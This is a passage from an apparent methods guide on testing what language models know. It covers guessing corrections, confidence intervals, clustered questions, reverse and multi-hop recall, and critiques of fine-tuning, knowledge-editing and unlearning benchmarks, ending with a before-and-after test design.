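Luo and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the same set of facts in several formats. It was right on about 77% of the true-or-false questions it attempted, 51% of the multiple-choice questions worded with "who", "where" and so on, and 20% of the short-answer questions with the same wording. If each tier used a different format, gaps like these could be mistaken for differences between the abilities being tested.

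Part of the gap comes from guessing. If a model knows a share *q* of the answers and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, its accuracy will be *q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*. Solving for *q* gives the usual correction:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Correcting for guessing lowers ChatGPT's score from 77% to 54% on true-or-false questions and from 51% to about 34% on four-option questions. The short-answer score stays at 20%, so the gap between formats narrows but doesn't close. Some of the remaining gap may reflect refusals, since ChatGPT declined different numbers of questions in each format.

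The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two of four options but knows nothing more will score 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers. The options can also reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, without showing it the questions. It scored 41%, which the formula for ten options would convert to knowing 34% of the answers.

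Mixing answer formats can hide a reversal curse. The six chat models that Lin, Fu and colleagues taught about fictional celebrities could almost never answer open reverse questions about the name-first facts, but they scored 53–71% on four-option versions after correction. A tester who compared these four-option scores with open direct scores would report only a moderate drop. The safest design uses short open answers in all three tiers and reports any multiple-choice results separately.

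Answer likelihood is even less comparable across tiers, because longer names tend to score lower and common names higher, whatever the question. Likelihood can still help detect weak traces of a fact if the tester accounts for these effects, as the advantage score for the reverse tier does.

### A worked example with 200 chains

Suppose a test has 200 two-hop chains. For each chain, the tester asks for both single facts, then asks the two-hop question and requires an immediate answer.

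| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows both facts | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Model lacks at least one fact | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| All chains | 54 | 146 | 200 |

Raw accuracy is 54/200 = 27%. Composability, which counts only the chains whose facts the model recalls correctly, is 48/120 = 40%. The compositionality gap is the remaining 60% of those chains.

With only 120 chains, the 40% is uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a range for a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions. For 95% confidence, *z* = 1.96 and the limits are

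[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which here gives about 32% to 49%. The simpler formula found in most textbooks, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same range in this case but fails near 0% and 100%. If a model answers none of 30 reverse questions correctly, the simple formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

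The six correct answers in the second row need an explanation, because the model apparently lacked a fact it needed for each of them. They make up 7.5% of those 80 chains and hint at shortcuts. If shortcuts succeed equally often when the model knows both facts, some of the 48 successes are shortcuts too. The guessing correction applies again, with 0.075 in place of 1/*k*:

corrected composability = (0.40 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.075) ≈ 35%

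The assumption that the rate is the same everywhere may well be wrong. A model tends to know facts about famous entities, which are also the ones that texts mention alongside the final answer, so shortcuts may be more common among the 120 chains. In that case, true composability is below 35%. But the model may also have known some of the supposedly missing facts and failed the single-fact questions through bad luck or strict grading. Some of the six answers would then be genuine compositions, and the correction would be too large. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 80 runs from about 3% to 15%, which alone would put the corrected figure anywhere from 29% to 38%. The tester should therefore report both 40% and 35% and state the assumption.

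### Comparing models on the same questions

Composability can mislead when two models know different facts. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o answered 438 two-hop questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 434, but Claude's composability was higher, at 8.4% versus 7.6%. These figures imply that Claude's score was based on about 5,200 questions and GPT-4o's on about 5,800. Claude may have been slightly better at combining facts, or GPT-4o's additional questions may have been harder.

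*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* therefore compares models only on questions where every model knows the individual facts and none could have guessed the answer. This can remove most of the data. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points, or 118 questions, so the two were compared on only about 1,760 questions. The shared questions also cover only facts that the weaker model knows, which are probably the better-known ones. Adding a third, much weaker model would shrink the set further, so comparing two models at a time is often better.

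Sharing questions also has a statistical benefit, because the tester can compare the models on each question. Suppose two models share 80 chains. Both are right on 24, only model A is right on 20, only model B is right on 8, and neither is right on the other 28. A scores 55% and B scores 40%. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95% range for the difference from just below 0 to 30 points, so the models might be equally good. The paired method described by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a range of about 2 to 28 points, which excludes zero. This method also works for comparing direct and reverse scores, since both come from the same facts.

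When a tester compares many models, some differences will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, adjusts the results for every pair tested, including pairs the tester does not report.

### Facts that share an entity

These intervals assume that each question provides independent evidence, but questions from a knowledge graph often share an entity. Suppose the 120 known chains start from 120 employees, ten at each of 12 observatories. If the model can't use "Harrow Observatory is in Velsk" as the second fact in a chain, it may get all ten Harrow questions wrong for the same reason.

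When groups have *m* questions each and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With ten questions per group and a modest correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 120 questions then carry about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the interval for composability widens from 32–49% to about 27–55%. The effect was even larger in a reading test Miller studied, which had many questions about each passage. Allowing for the groups tripled the standard error (the typical size of the random error in a score). Many published results probably have the same flaw. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an analysis by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small.

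The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. A program draws 12 observatories at random, allowing repeats, and calculates composability from all the questions about them. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that estimates how much the groups differ, but it assumes that questions are equally closely related in every group. Neither method can make up for having very few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals adjusted for groups are also too narrow in small tests. A tester who invents the facts can avoid most of the problem by giving every chain its own person, observatory and town, which also ensures that each reverse question has only one answer.

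Rewordings of a question and repeated samples from the model also form groups. They make the result for each fact more reliable but are no substitute for testing more facts. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, taking four samples per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, and no number of samples reduces it by more than two-thirds.

### What each pattern of results could mean

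Results on a single fact can show almost any pattern by luck, so the table below applies to groups of facts. "Multi-hop" refers to multi-hop questions that the model answers immediately, unless the table mentions written reasoning.

| The model succeeds at | Competing explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | It lacks the reverse link and cannot combine facts, or it misunderstands the other questions | Ask the failed questions again with the facts in the prompt. Success points to a problem with stored facts |
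| Direct and reverse | It cannot combine stored facts internally, or it misunderstands the multi-hop questions | Allow written reasoning. If it then succeeds, it understands the questions and can use both facts |
| Direct, and multi-hop with written reasoning only | It cannot combine stored facts internally, or it cannot answer this kind of question immediately under any conditions | Require an immediate answer with both facts in the prompt. Success points to difficulty combining stored facts |
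| Multi-hop without the single facts | It uses a shortcut, or the single-fact questions are badly worded or too strictly graded | Reword and regrade the single-fact questions, then ask the multi-hop question without the first entity |
| All three | It can use the facts in both directions and combine them, or its training text contained the reverse statements and final answers | Teach it invented facts in one order and in separate documents, then repeat all three tiers |

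The six unexplained successes in the worked example fit the fourth pattern. If rewording the single-fact questions shows that the model knows both facts in four of those chains, the shortcut rate among the rest drops to 2 in 76, or under 3%. The tester should reword these questions for all 80 chains, not just the successes, because the model may also have known some of the facts in the chains it got wrong.

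In the third pattern, the model also fails the reverse tier. The multi-hop questions use both facts in the trained direction, so the model's written reasoning on them cannot show whether the reverse link is missing. To look for a weak reverse link, the tester needs the log-probability test from the reverse tier.

### Three abilities or one ability at three difficulties

The tiers could also measure a single ability, such as general skill at recalling facts, at three levels of difficulty, so separate scores do not prove that the tiers measure separate abilities. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what its makers intend. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component of an ability separately and first testing any knowledge the task requires, which supports having a direct tier before a multi-hop one.

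Correlations across many models can help show whether the tiers measure different abilities. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A tester could divide each tier into two halves with different facts. If the two reverse halves correlate with each other no more strongly than with the direct halves, the reverse tier adds little to a ranking of models. All the halves should use the same answer format, because Chandak and colleagues found that changing the format alone reorders models.

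Large models will probably beat small ones in all three tiers, so scores on the tiers would correlate even if they measured separate abilities. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, which included detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and one underlying factor explained 72% of the variation they shared. That factor rose with model size, and the average correlation fell to 0.48 once Kearns allowed for size.

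The scale of the scores also affects how many abilities the analysis finds. When Kearns corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, two large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining about 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Kearns attributes this split to a statistical model that accounts for size, but the version without size produced nearly the same split. The change of scale therefore seems to be the main reason, and a count of abilities based on correlations alone is not very secure.

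Interventions provide stronger evidence. If all three tiers measured one ability, a model that beat another in one tier would not do worse than it in a different tier, apart from random error. But the masked diffusion models described earlier beat the next-token models on reverse questions and did worse than two of them on direct ones. Training on reversed text also raised reverse scores sharply while hardly changing direct ones. Direct and reverse recall are therefore separate abilities for newly taught facts.

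Written reasoning does not separate direct and reverse recall in the same way. It raised GPT-5's score more on reverse questions than on direct ones, but the direct score had less room to rise. The odds of a correct answer rose roughly fourfold on direct questions and nearly fivefold on reverse ones. An improvement in one general ability could produce almost the same result, so the larger gain on reverse questions does not show that written reasoning helps reverse recall in particular.

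It is harder to say whether latent composition is a separate ability. Several training methods improved two-hop answers, but in many of these experiments the models already recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so their direct scores could barely rise. Few of the experiments included reverse questions. A better experiment would train four copies of a model on the same invented facts, stopping while direct accuracy was still well below 100%. One copy would get only the facts, another would also get reversed text, a third would also get combined statements that leave out the bridge entity, and the last would get both additions. The direct and two-hop questions would use facts that appeared in neither addition, and the reverse questions would use facts from the reversed text. If reversed text improved only reverse recall and combined statements improved only two-hop answers, that would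 be good evidence for three abilities. If either addition raised all the scores, a single ability would be the simpler explanation.

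## Using the tiers to judge whether training has added or changed knowledge

Testing a model only after fine-tuning it on a company's knowledge graph cannot show what the training added, because the model may already have known some of the facts. Comparing scores from before and after training is better, but scores can also rise because the model has got used to the question format or become better at guessing. The GLaM study by Dernbach and colleagues illustrates this problem. It tested all three tiers before and after training, but its results are less clear than they look.

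### Two graphs turned into text

Dernbach and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on two graphs. One was part of UMLS, a medical knowledge graph, from which they took 126,149 triples with four relations, such as "may treat" and "risk factor of". The other came from DBLP and similar databases of academic publications, and covered 19,577 papers with their authors, venues and abstracts. The researchers compared several ways of turning a graph into training text:

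| Method | What one training text contains |
|---|---|
| Triples | A single link |
| Relational grouping | Everything one entity links to through one relation, such as all the treatments for a disease |
| Adjacency list | All the links of one entity |
| Summarisation | The grouped facts, which a language model has rewritten in plainer words |
| Node descriptors | A description of an unfamiliar entity, such as the topics an author has published on |

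They asked open questions in each tier, and also versions with five options. Four of the options were random entries from the graph, so blind guessing would score 20%. These are the five-option results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Graph | Tier, as the study names it | Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | Direct | 7,710 | 61.2% | 100% |
| UMLS | Reverse | 11,130 | 57.2% | 59.7% |
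| UMLS | "Multi-hop" | 3,347 | 61.1% | 91.9% |
| DBLP | Direct | 13,704 | 35.3% | 78.6% |
| DBLP | Reverse | 13,704 | 36.2% | 75.7% |
| DBLP | "Multi-hop" | 5,873 | 28.0% | 73.3% |

At face value, the model learned the medical facts perfectly, could hardly use them in reverse, and became good at combining them. On the publications graph, it improved by a similar amount in every tier.

### Why the "multi-hop" tier tests something else

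The "multi-hop" tier in Dernbach and colleagues' tests seems to consist of questions about papers and medical facts that they held out of training. They split their questions 70:30, using the larger part for training and direct recall and the smaller part for the "multi-hop" tier. For DBLP, the 13,704 direct questions and 5,873 "multi-hop" questions add up to exactly the number of papers, 19,577. The UMLS questions divide in about the same proportion.

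Their example of a "multi-hop" question gives an author's name, the title of a planned paper and the venue, and asks whom the author should work with. A model cannot deduce the answer by combining facts about other papers. The researchers compare the task to link prediction. A good score shows that the model can guess missing links, not that it can join two facts it has learned.

The untrained model's results on UMLS fit this reading. It scored 61.2% on the direct questions and 61.1% on the "multi-hop" ones, although questions that needed two facts should have been harder. Randomly dividing a single set of questions would likely produce scores this close.

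Despite the split, the model may have seen some of the held-out facts in training, because each training sample contained text about part of the graph as well as questions. If that text stated held-out facts, the "multi-hop" questions partly tested recall rather than composition.

### How much of the improvement was new knowledge

If the held-out questions really were about untaught facts, they serve as an unplanned control. On DBLP, the model gained 43 points on papers from the training set and 45 points on held-out papers. On UMLS, it gained 39 points on taught facts and 31 on held-out ones. Most of the improvement in the direct tier therefore did not require learning the specific facts tested.

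The wrong options were chosen at random, which probably explains much of this. If a question asks for a treatment and three of the options are diseases, a model that has learned what treatments look like can do well without knowing the answer. Dernbach and colleagues similarly suggest that the model learned to tell good answers from poor ones even where it did not know the right one. The comparison is only rough, because the DBLP questions about held-out papers have a different form from the direct ones, and the direct score on UMLS was 100%, so it could not go higher. That score also comes from questions in the training set, so it may reflect repetition more than recall.

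The scores on the open questions don't clearly show whether training added knowledge. The researchers used BERTScore, which measures how close the words of a response are in meaning to those of the expected answer. On the direct UMLS questions, the model already scored 0.61 before training, and the best 7-billion-parameter version reached 0.72. Llama 2 surely knew some of the medical facts beforehand, but a sentence that names the wrong drug can also score fairly high, and BERTScore doesn't distinguish the two. On DBLP, where most of the names were unfamiliar, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.42. The researchers describe this as a 142% improvement, against 18% for UMLS, but the larger percentage is due in large part to the low starting score.

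### Why reverse recall improved on only one graph

After training, the reverse score on DBLP more than doubled, while on UMLS it rose by 2.5 points. One possible reason is that the DBLP training text stated facts in both orders. The program that produced the text visited every entity in the graph and wrote about its surroundings. If it treated authors as entities, some texts would have started from a paper and others from an author, and many of the supposed reverse questions would have been direct. This explanation is an inference from the method, since the published example, "[title] was written by Anders Berglund", puts the paper first.

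However, the program should have visited drugs as well as diseases, so this explanation works only if the medical text followed each link in only one direction. Alternatively, the node descriptors may explain the result, because a description of an author's topics would help a model choose the right title from five even if it had never linked the author to that paper. A log of which entity came first in each text would help decide between these explanations.

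The study still supports some conclusions. On UMLS, a model that answered every direct question correctly barely improved on the reverse questions, even with the answer among the options, which agrees with the experiments on the reversal curse. The form of the training text also had a large effect on the direct DBLP score. Training on single triples lowered it from 0.18 to 0.10, relational grouping raised it to 0.26, and a combination of adjacency lists, descriptors and summaries raised it to 0.42. Whatever the test is called, a model that picks a suitable collaborator from five candidates 73% of the time may be valuable to its users.

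### Four levels of learning

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Memorizing is Not Enough*, separate memory from reasoning more carefully. Their test, DeepKnowledge, has four levels:

- **Memorisation:** complete a sentence from the training text.
- **Retrieval:** answer reworded questions about the same fact.
- **Reasoning:** apply one to three steps to new facts, where each step follows a link or compares two values.
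- **Association:** do the same with a mixture of new facts and facts the model already knew.

The one-step reasoning questions include ordinary two-hop questions, such as one about the citizenship of the performer of "My Sweet Lord".

The researchers generated 109,860 facts about invented entities and collected 26,477 real facts that Llama 3 8B could already recall. They then continued the model's pretraining on new facts and compared five kinds of training text, each of which presented each fact 20 times. The table gives the scores for entirely new facts after training on four of these kinds of text. The fifth, plain paraphrasing, improved retrieval less than paraphrasing in varied styles such as news, lyrics and dialogue.

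| Training text | Memorisation | Retrieval | Reasoning, one step | Reasoning, two steps | Association, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, repeated | 97.7% | 19.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Paraphrases in varied styles | 93.7% | 63.7% | 43.3% | 31.3% | 49.7% |
| Paraphrases, with one-step questions and answers | 92.0% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 34.3% | 42.0% |
| Paraphrases, with one-step questions and worked reasoning | 97.3% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 41.0% | 48.3% |

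The model saw three worked examples before answering the reasoning and association questions, and it wrote out its reasoning in its answers. It saw no examples for the other two levels.

The first row shows the same failure as the invented biographies that were each written in only one wording. The models memorised the text but could not answer questions about it. The memorisation was also fragile. When Xu and colleagues put three examples before the sentence, the score after repetition fell from 97.7% to 40.3%.

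The columns are harder to compare with each other. Memorisation and retrieval required free text, while the reasoning and association questions were multiple choice. Guessing among even ten options would score 10%, so results of 3% and 5% probably mean that the model often failed to give a usable option. Repetition may have damaged its ability to follow the format, in which case the low scores are weak evidence of whether it could combine the facts.

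A better baseline is the model's performance, before this training, on real facts it had already learned. With written reasoning, it correctly answered 64.0% of two-step questions about those facts, compared with 41.0% for new facts after the most successful kind of training. Incomplete recall may explain some of the gap, since retrieval accuracy for the new facts reached only 74.0%. DeepKnowledge has no reverse tier, so it can't show whether the same training text would help with reverse questions. Its main results also come from a single model.

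### New facts from Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes about ten surprising facts a day under the heading "Did you know". In *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned 12,290 of them into a set of 77,180 questions called WikiDYK. One fact is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a woman's point of view. Some questions ask for the song, and others for another detail, in this case whose point of view it was. The multi-hop version describes West as an American artist born in 1977 and asks which song had a chorus from a female perspective. A separate set tests older knowledge, for example by describing West and asking for his name.

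The researchers trained models in several ways, exposing them to each fact 1,000 times. Llama 3.1 predicts the next token. Flan-T5 can use the words on both sides of a gap, as BERT does. A response counts as correct if it contains the expected answer.

| Model and training | Main entity | Other detail | Multi-hop | Older knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 1.9% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 58.5% |
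| Trained on next-token prediction | 1.5% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 45.3% |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 6.9% | 15.7% | 1.0% | 39.4% |
| Trained to fill gaps | 16.1% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 42.0% |
| Untrained, with three retrieved articles in the prompt | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.0% | 40.9% |
| Flan-T5 770M, untrained | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 10.5% |
| Trained to fill gaps | 46.1% | 25.6% | 3.9% | 15.5% |

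Zhang, Yu and colleagues go too far in concluding that next-token prediction is unsuitable for teaching new facts. Their next-token training repeated the same text 1,000 times, which is close to the condition that produced 19% retrieval in DeepKnowledge. They also conclude that models which read in both directions may learn new facts better, but the models they compared differed in several other ways. For example, they updated all of Flan-T5's weights but trained only a small set of added weights in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. When they trained all the weights of a smaller Llama on generated questions and answers, it named the main entity 16.9% of the time, more than twice the larger model's score with the same method.

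The multi-hop scores are all low, even though the questions allow a shortcut. A model could answer "Gold Digger" from the female perspective alone, without working out that the artist is West. Missing facts explain part of this, since Llama could rarely name the main entity either. But Flan-T5 named it 46% of the time and still answered under 4% of the multi-hop questions.

Many tests omit the last column, which covers questions about what the model knew before training. All three kinds of training lowered Llama's score on these questions by 13 to 19 points. The smaller Llama's score fell further, from 28% to 5%. A tester who checked only the new facts would have counted that training as a success.

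### Testing whether a correction spreads

Corrections are a further problem because the new answer must replace one the model already has. *MQuAKE* tests whether the model's answers to questions that depend on the corrected fact also change. If an edit changes the model's answer for who is British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too.

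The researchers kept only chains in which the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could recall every fact. They then edited one or more facts in each chain and measured whether the model could recall the edited facts, whether it could recall every fact in the new chain, and whether it could answer the multi-hop question. Each multi-hop question came in three wordings, and a correct answer to any one of them counted as a success. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer that the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in Beijing.

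The table shows the results for GPT-J. MEND, ROME and MEMIT are editing methods that change a model's weights.

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | All single facts recalled | Multi-hop, immediate | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
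| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Since GPT-J recalled all the original facts, its composability before editing was 40.5%. After editing with ROME, it was at most 7.4/84.6, or about 9%. The drop probably overstates the damage, because some of the original answers could have come from shortcuts. Many web pages may mention WALL-E alongside the location of Pixar's headquarters, but none would have connected the film with Beijing. The score after editing is therefore the better measure of whether the model combines facts.

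RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues described earlier, covers more kinds of consequence and checks that the edit leaves other facts unchanged. Its two-hop questions gave the worst results, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024). The method that did best overall states the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

### What later checks found

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors corrupt "up to 33% or 76%" of *MQuAKE*, but each figure applies only to a particular way of using the data. The 33% are the 998 items mentioned earlier that conflict when a model receives all 3,000 items' edits at once. The 76% applies to a smaller set of real changes over time, when a tester makes the edits for 100 items and then also asks about the unedited ones. Neither problem affects the original study's results in the table above, because they come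 from editing one item at a time and asking only about edited items.

Another fault is that in 672 of the 3,000 items, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one item should ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings ask for Mohler's own religion. Editing the employer then changes the listed answer but not the correct answer to the question as worded.

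The repairs raised the score of a strong method much more than that of a weak one. On altered facts, with 1,000 items edited, GWalk, the auditors' own method, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%, while a method called MeLLo rose only from 14.4% to 14.6%. This makes sense, because faulty questions mostly lower the scores of methods that would otherwise have answered them correctly. Both methods look up the new facts in an external store, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had learned the facts in its weights.

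*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ROME, which writes each new fact into one layer. The paper groups two-hop questions by whether the edited fact is the first or second hop, and tests copying the edit into six layers.

| Edited fact | Layers edited | Edited fact recalled | Other fact recalled | Two-hop question |
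|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | Layer 5 | 92.5% | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| First hop | Six layers | 97.5% | 88.3% | 23.3% |
| Second hop | Layer 5 | 79.7% | 74.9% | 3.9% |
| Second hop | Six layers | 91.6% | 50.1% | 39.8% |

A second-hop fact in layer 5 may come too early to be of use, since the model must identify the bridge entity before it can look up anything about it. Copying the fact into later layers should help, and the two-hop score did rise to 39.8%. But the score may have risen because the model was repeating the edited answer, which is also the right answer to the two-hop question when the edit concerns the second hop. After an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model that replies "Spain" to anything related will pass. The researchers did find that the model tends to give the edited answer whatever the question, and recall of the other fact fell to 50.1%. When the edit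 concerned the first hop, repeating the edited answer could not help, and copying the edit into more layers did not improve the two-hop score.

Even the direct scores for edited facts may be too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that single edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time, against 96.8% in earlier reports. The gap arose mainly because earlier tests used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token and so reveals its content and length. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that the choice of metric can change which editing method scores best, and that searching responses for the expected words tends to accept wrong answers.

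### Facts that conflict with what the model learned

The edits in *MQuAKE* are mostly false, which makes them easy to control but unlike the changes that users need. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, used real facts that each model lacks or has wrong. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions each from Wikidata, programming and mathematics. The researchers divided each question into single facts and asked for each fact ten times. They counted it as known if the correct answer was the most frequent one. They then supplied the missing facts in several ways and asked the full question. The Wikidata questions need four facts on average, and the models could write out their reasoning. These are the shares of correct final answers on the Wikidata questions:

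| Model | No facts supplied | Missing facts in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1% | 90.9% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8% | 91.6% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% | 93.7% | – |

Fine-tuning the Qwen models on the facts used in the prompt condition barely improved their scores, and their results in that condition rule out badly worded questions as the main cause. The scores alone don't show whether the models failed to store the facts or failed to use them, but testing direct recall after fine-tuning would. Llama's result is harder to interpret because the model hardly improved even with the facts in the prompt, so its failure after fine-tuning may have nothing to do with stored knowledge.

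Feng, Chen and colleagues emphasise that correct new facts can worsen a model's performance. Their tables support this only weakly where the researchers added the facts to the prompt, because every such drop is within the margins of error, and the larger drops occurred with other methods. Irrelevant facts in the prompt did more harm. When the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 questions instead of one, the smallest Qwen model's score, counting only correct answers with complete reasoning, fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%.

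The same stricter score shows how often a model may answer correctly despite not knowing a required fact. Without extra facts, GPT-4.1-mini got 49.8% of the final answers right, but only 22.9% of its responses were right and also included every required fact. Some of the other correct responses may just have left out a step. In others, a model may use an outdated entity that happens to share the right answer, such as a former president whose spouse was born in the same place as the current one's. It is therefore best to test a correction only with questions whose answer it changes.

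### Checking whether a fact is gone

Some training aims to remove a fact, for instance because it is private. A direct question is a poor test of removal, since the model may still reveal the fact when asked a different question. *GONE* (2026) describes a benchmark that removes single triples and then uses multi-hop chains and inverse questions to test whether they remain. It uses Wikidata for the inverse questions because relations such as "capital of" have a unique answer in reverse. It also checks whether the model can still answer questions about nearby facts.

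Suppose someone removes the fact that Mira Tolland directs Harrow Observatory. If the model no longer answers the direct question but still names Tolland when asked who directs the observatory, the removal has failed. Success in any tier counts against the removal, which is the opposite of the rule for new knowledge. A failure on the reverse question is evidence of removal only if the model could answer that question beforehand. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore tests removal only on facts that the model got right beforehand.

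A correct answer can also come from inference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model could still infer it if it retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Whether this counts as a failure depends on why the fact was removed. Someone protecting a secret must remove the supporting facts too, whereas someone correcting a database error may not care.

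### A before-and-after test

A tester can avoid most of the problems in these studies with a fairly short procedure:

1. Write all three tiers from the same facts, and log the order of the entities in every training text. Add a set of questions about older, unrelated knowledge.
2. Ask the original model every question, several times and without the facts in the prompt. Set aside the facts it already knows.
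3. Make two copies of the model. Train one on the new facts and on practice questions about other entities. Train the other, the untrained control, only on the practice questions.
4. Ask both copies every question again, with the same prompts, number of samples and grading. Ask the multi-hop questions both with and without written reasoning.
5. Repeat the questions with the facts in the prompt, for the original model and for both copies.

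Since both copies start from the same model and get the same practice, the effect of the new facts is the difference between their final scores:

effect of the facts = score of the trained copy − score of the control

Suppose a test on invented facts gives these results:

| Tier | Original model | Control | Trained copy | Effect of the facts | Trained copy, facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
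| Direct | 5% | 20% | 85% | 65 points | 99% |
| Reverse | 5% | 20% | 22% | 2 points | 97% |
| Two-hop, immediate | 5% | 18% | 20% | 2 points | 95% |
| Two-hop, written reasoning | 5% | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 98% |

The control shows that practice and guessing account for nearly all of the 17-point rise in the reverse score. The last column shows that the model understands the questions. The model has learned the facts in the trained direction and can combine them when it writes out the steps, but training has produced little or no reverse recall or latent composition.

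If the trained copy fails even when the prompt contains the facts, and the original model succeeds, the training has damaged something other than the facts, perhaps the ability to follow the answer format. If both fail, the tester should rewrite the questions. If the trained copy loses older knowledge and the control does not, this suggests that the new facts caused the loss, although the extra training itself could also have caused it. Training the control on an equal amount of text about unrelated invented entities removes that doubt.

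When testing corrected facts, the tester should also count new, old and other answers separately. A model that still gives the old answer to the two-hop question has not applied the correction there, while one that gives some other answer may have lost the old fact without being able to use the new one.
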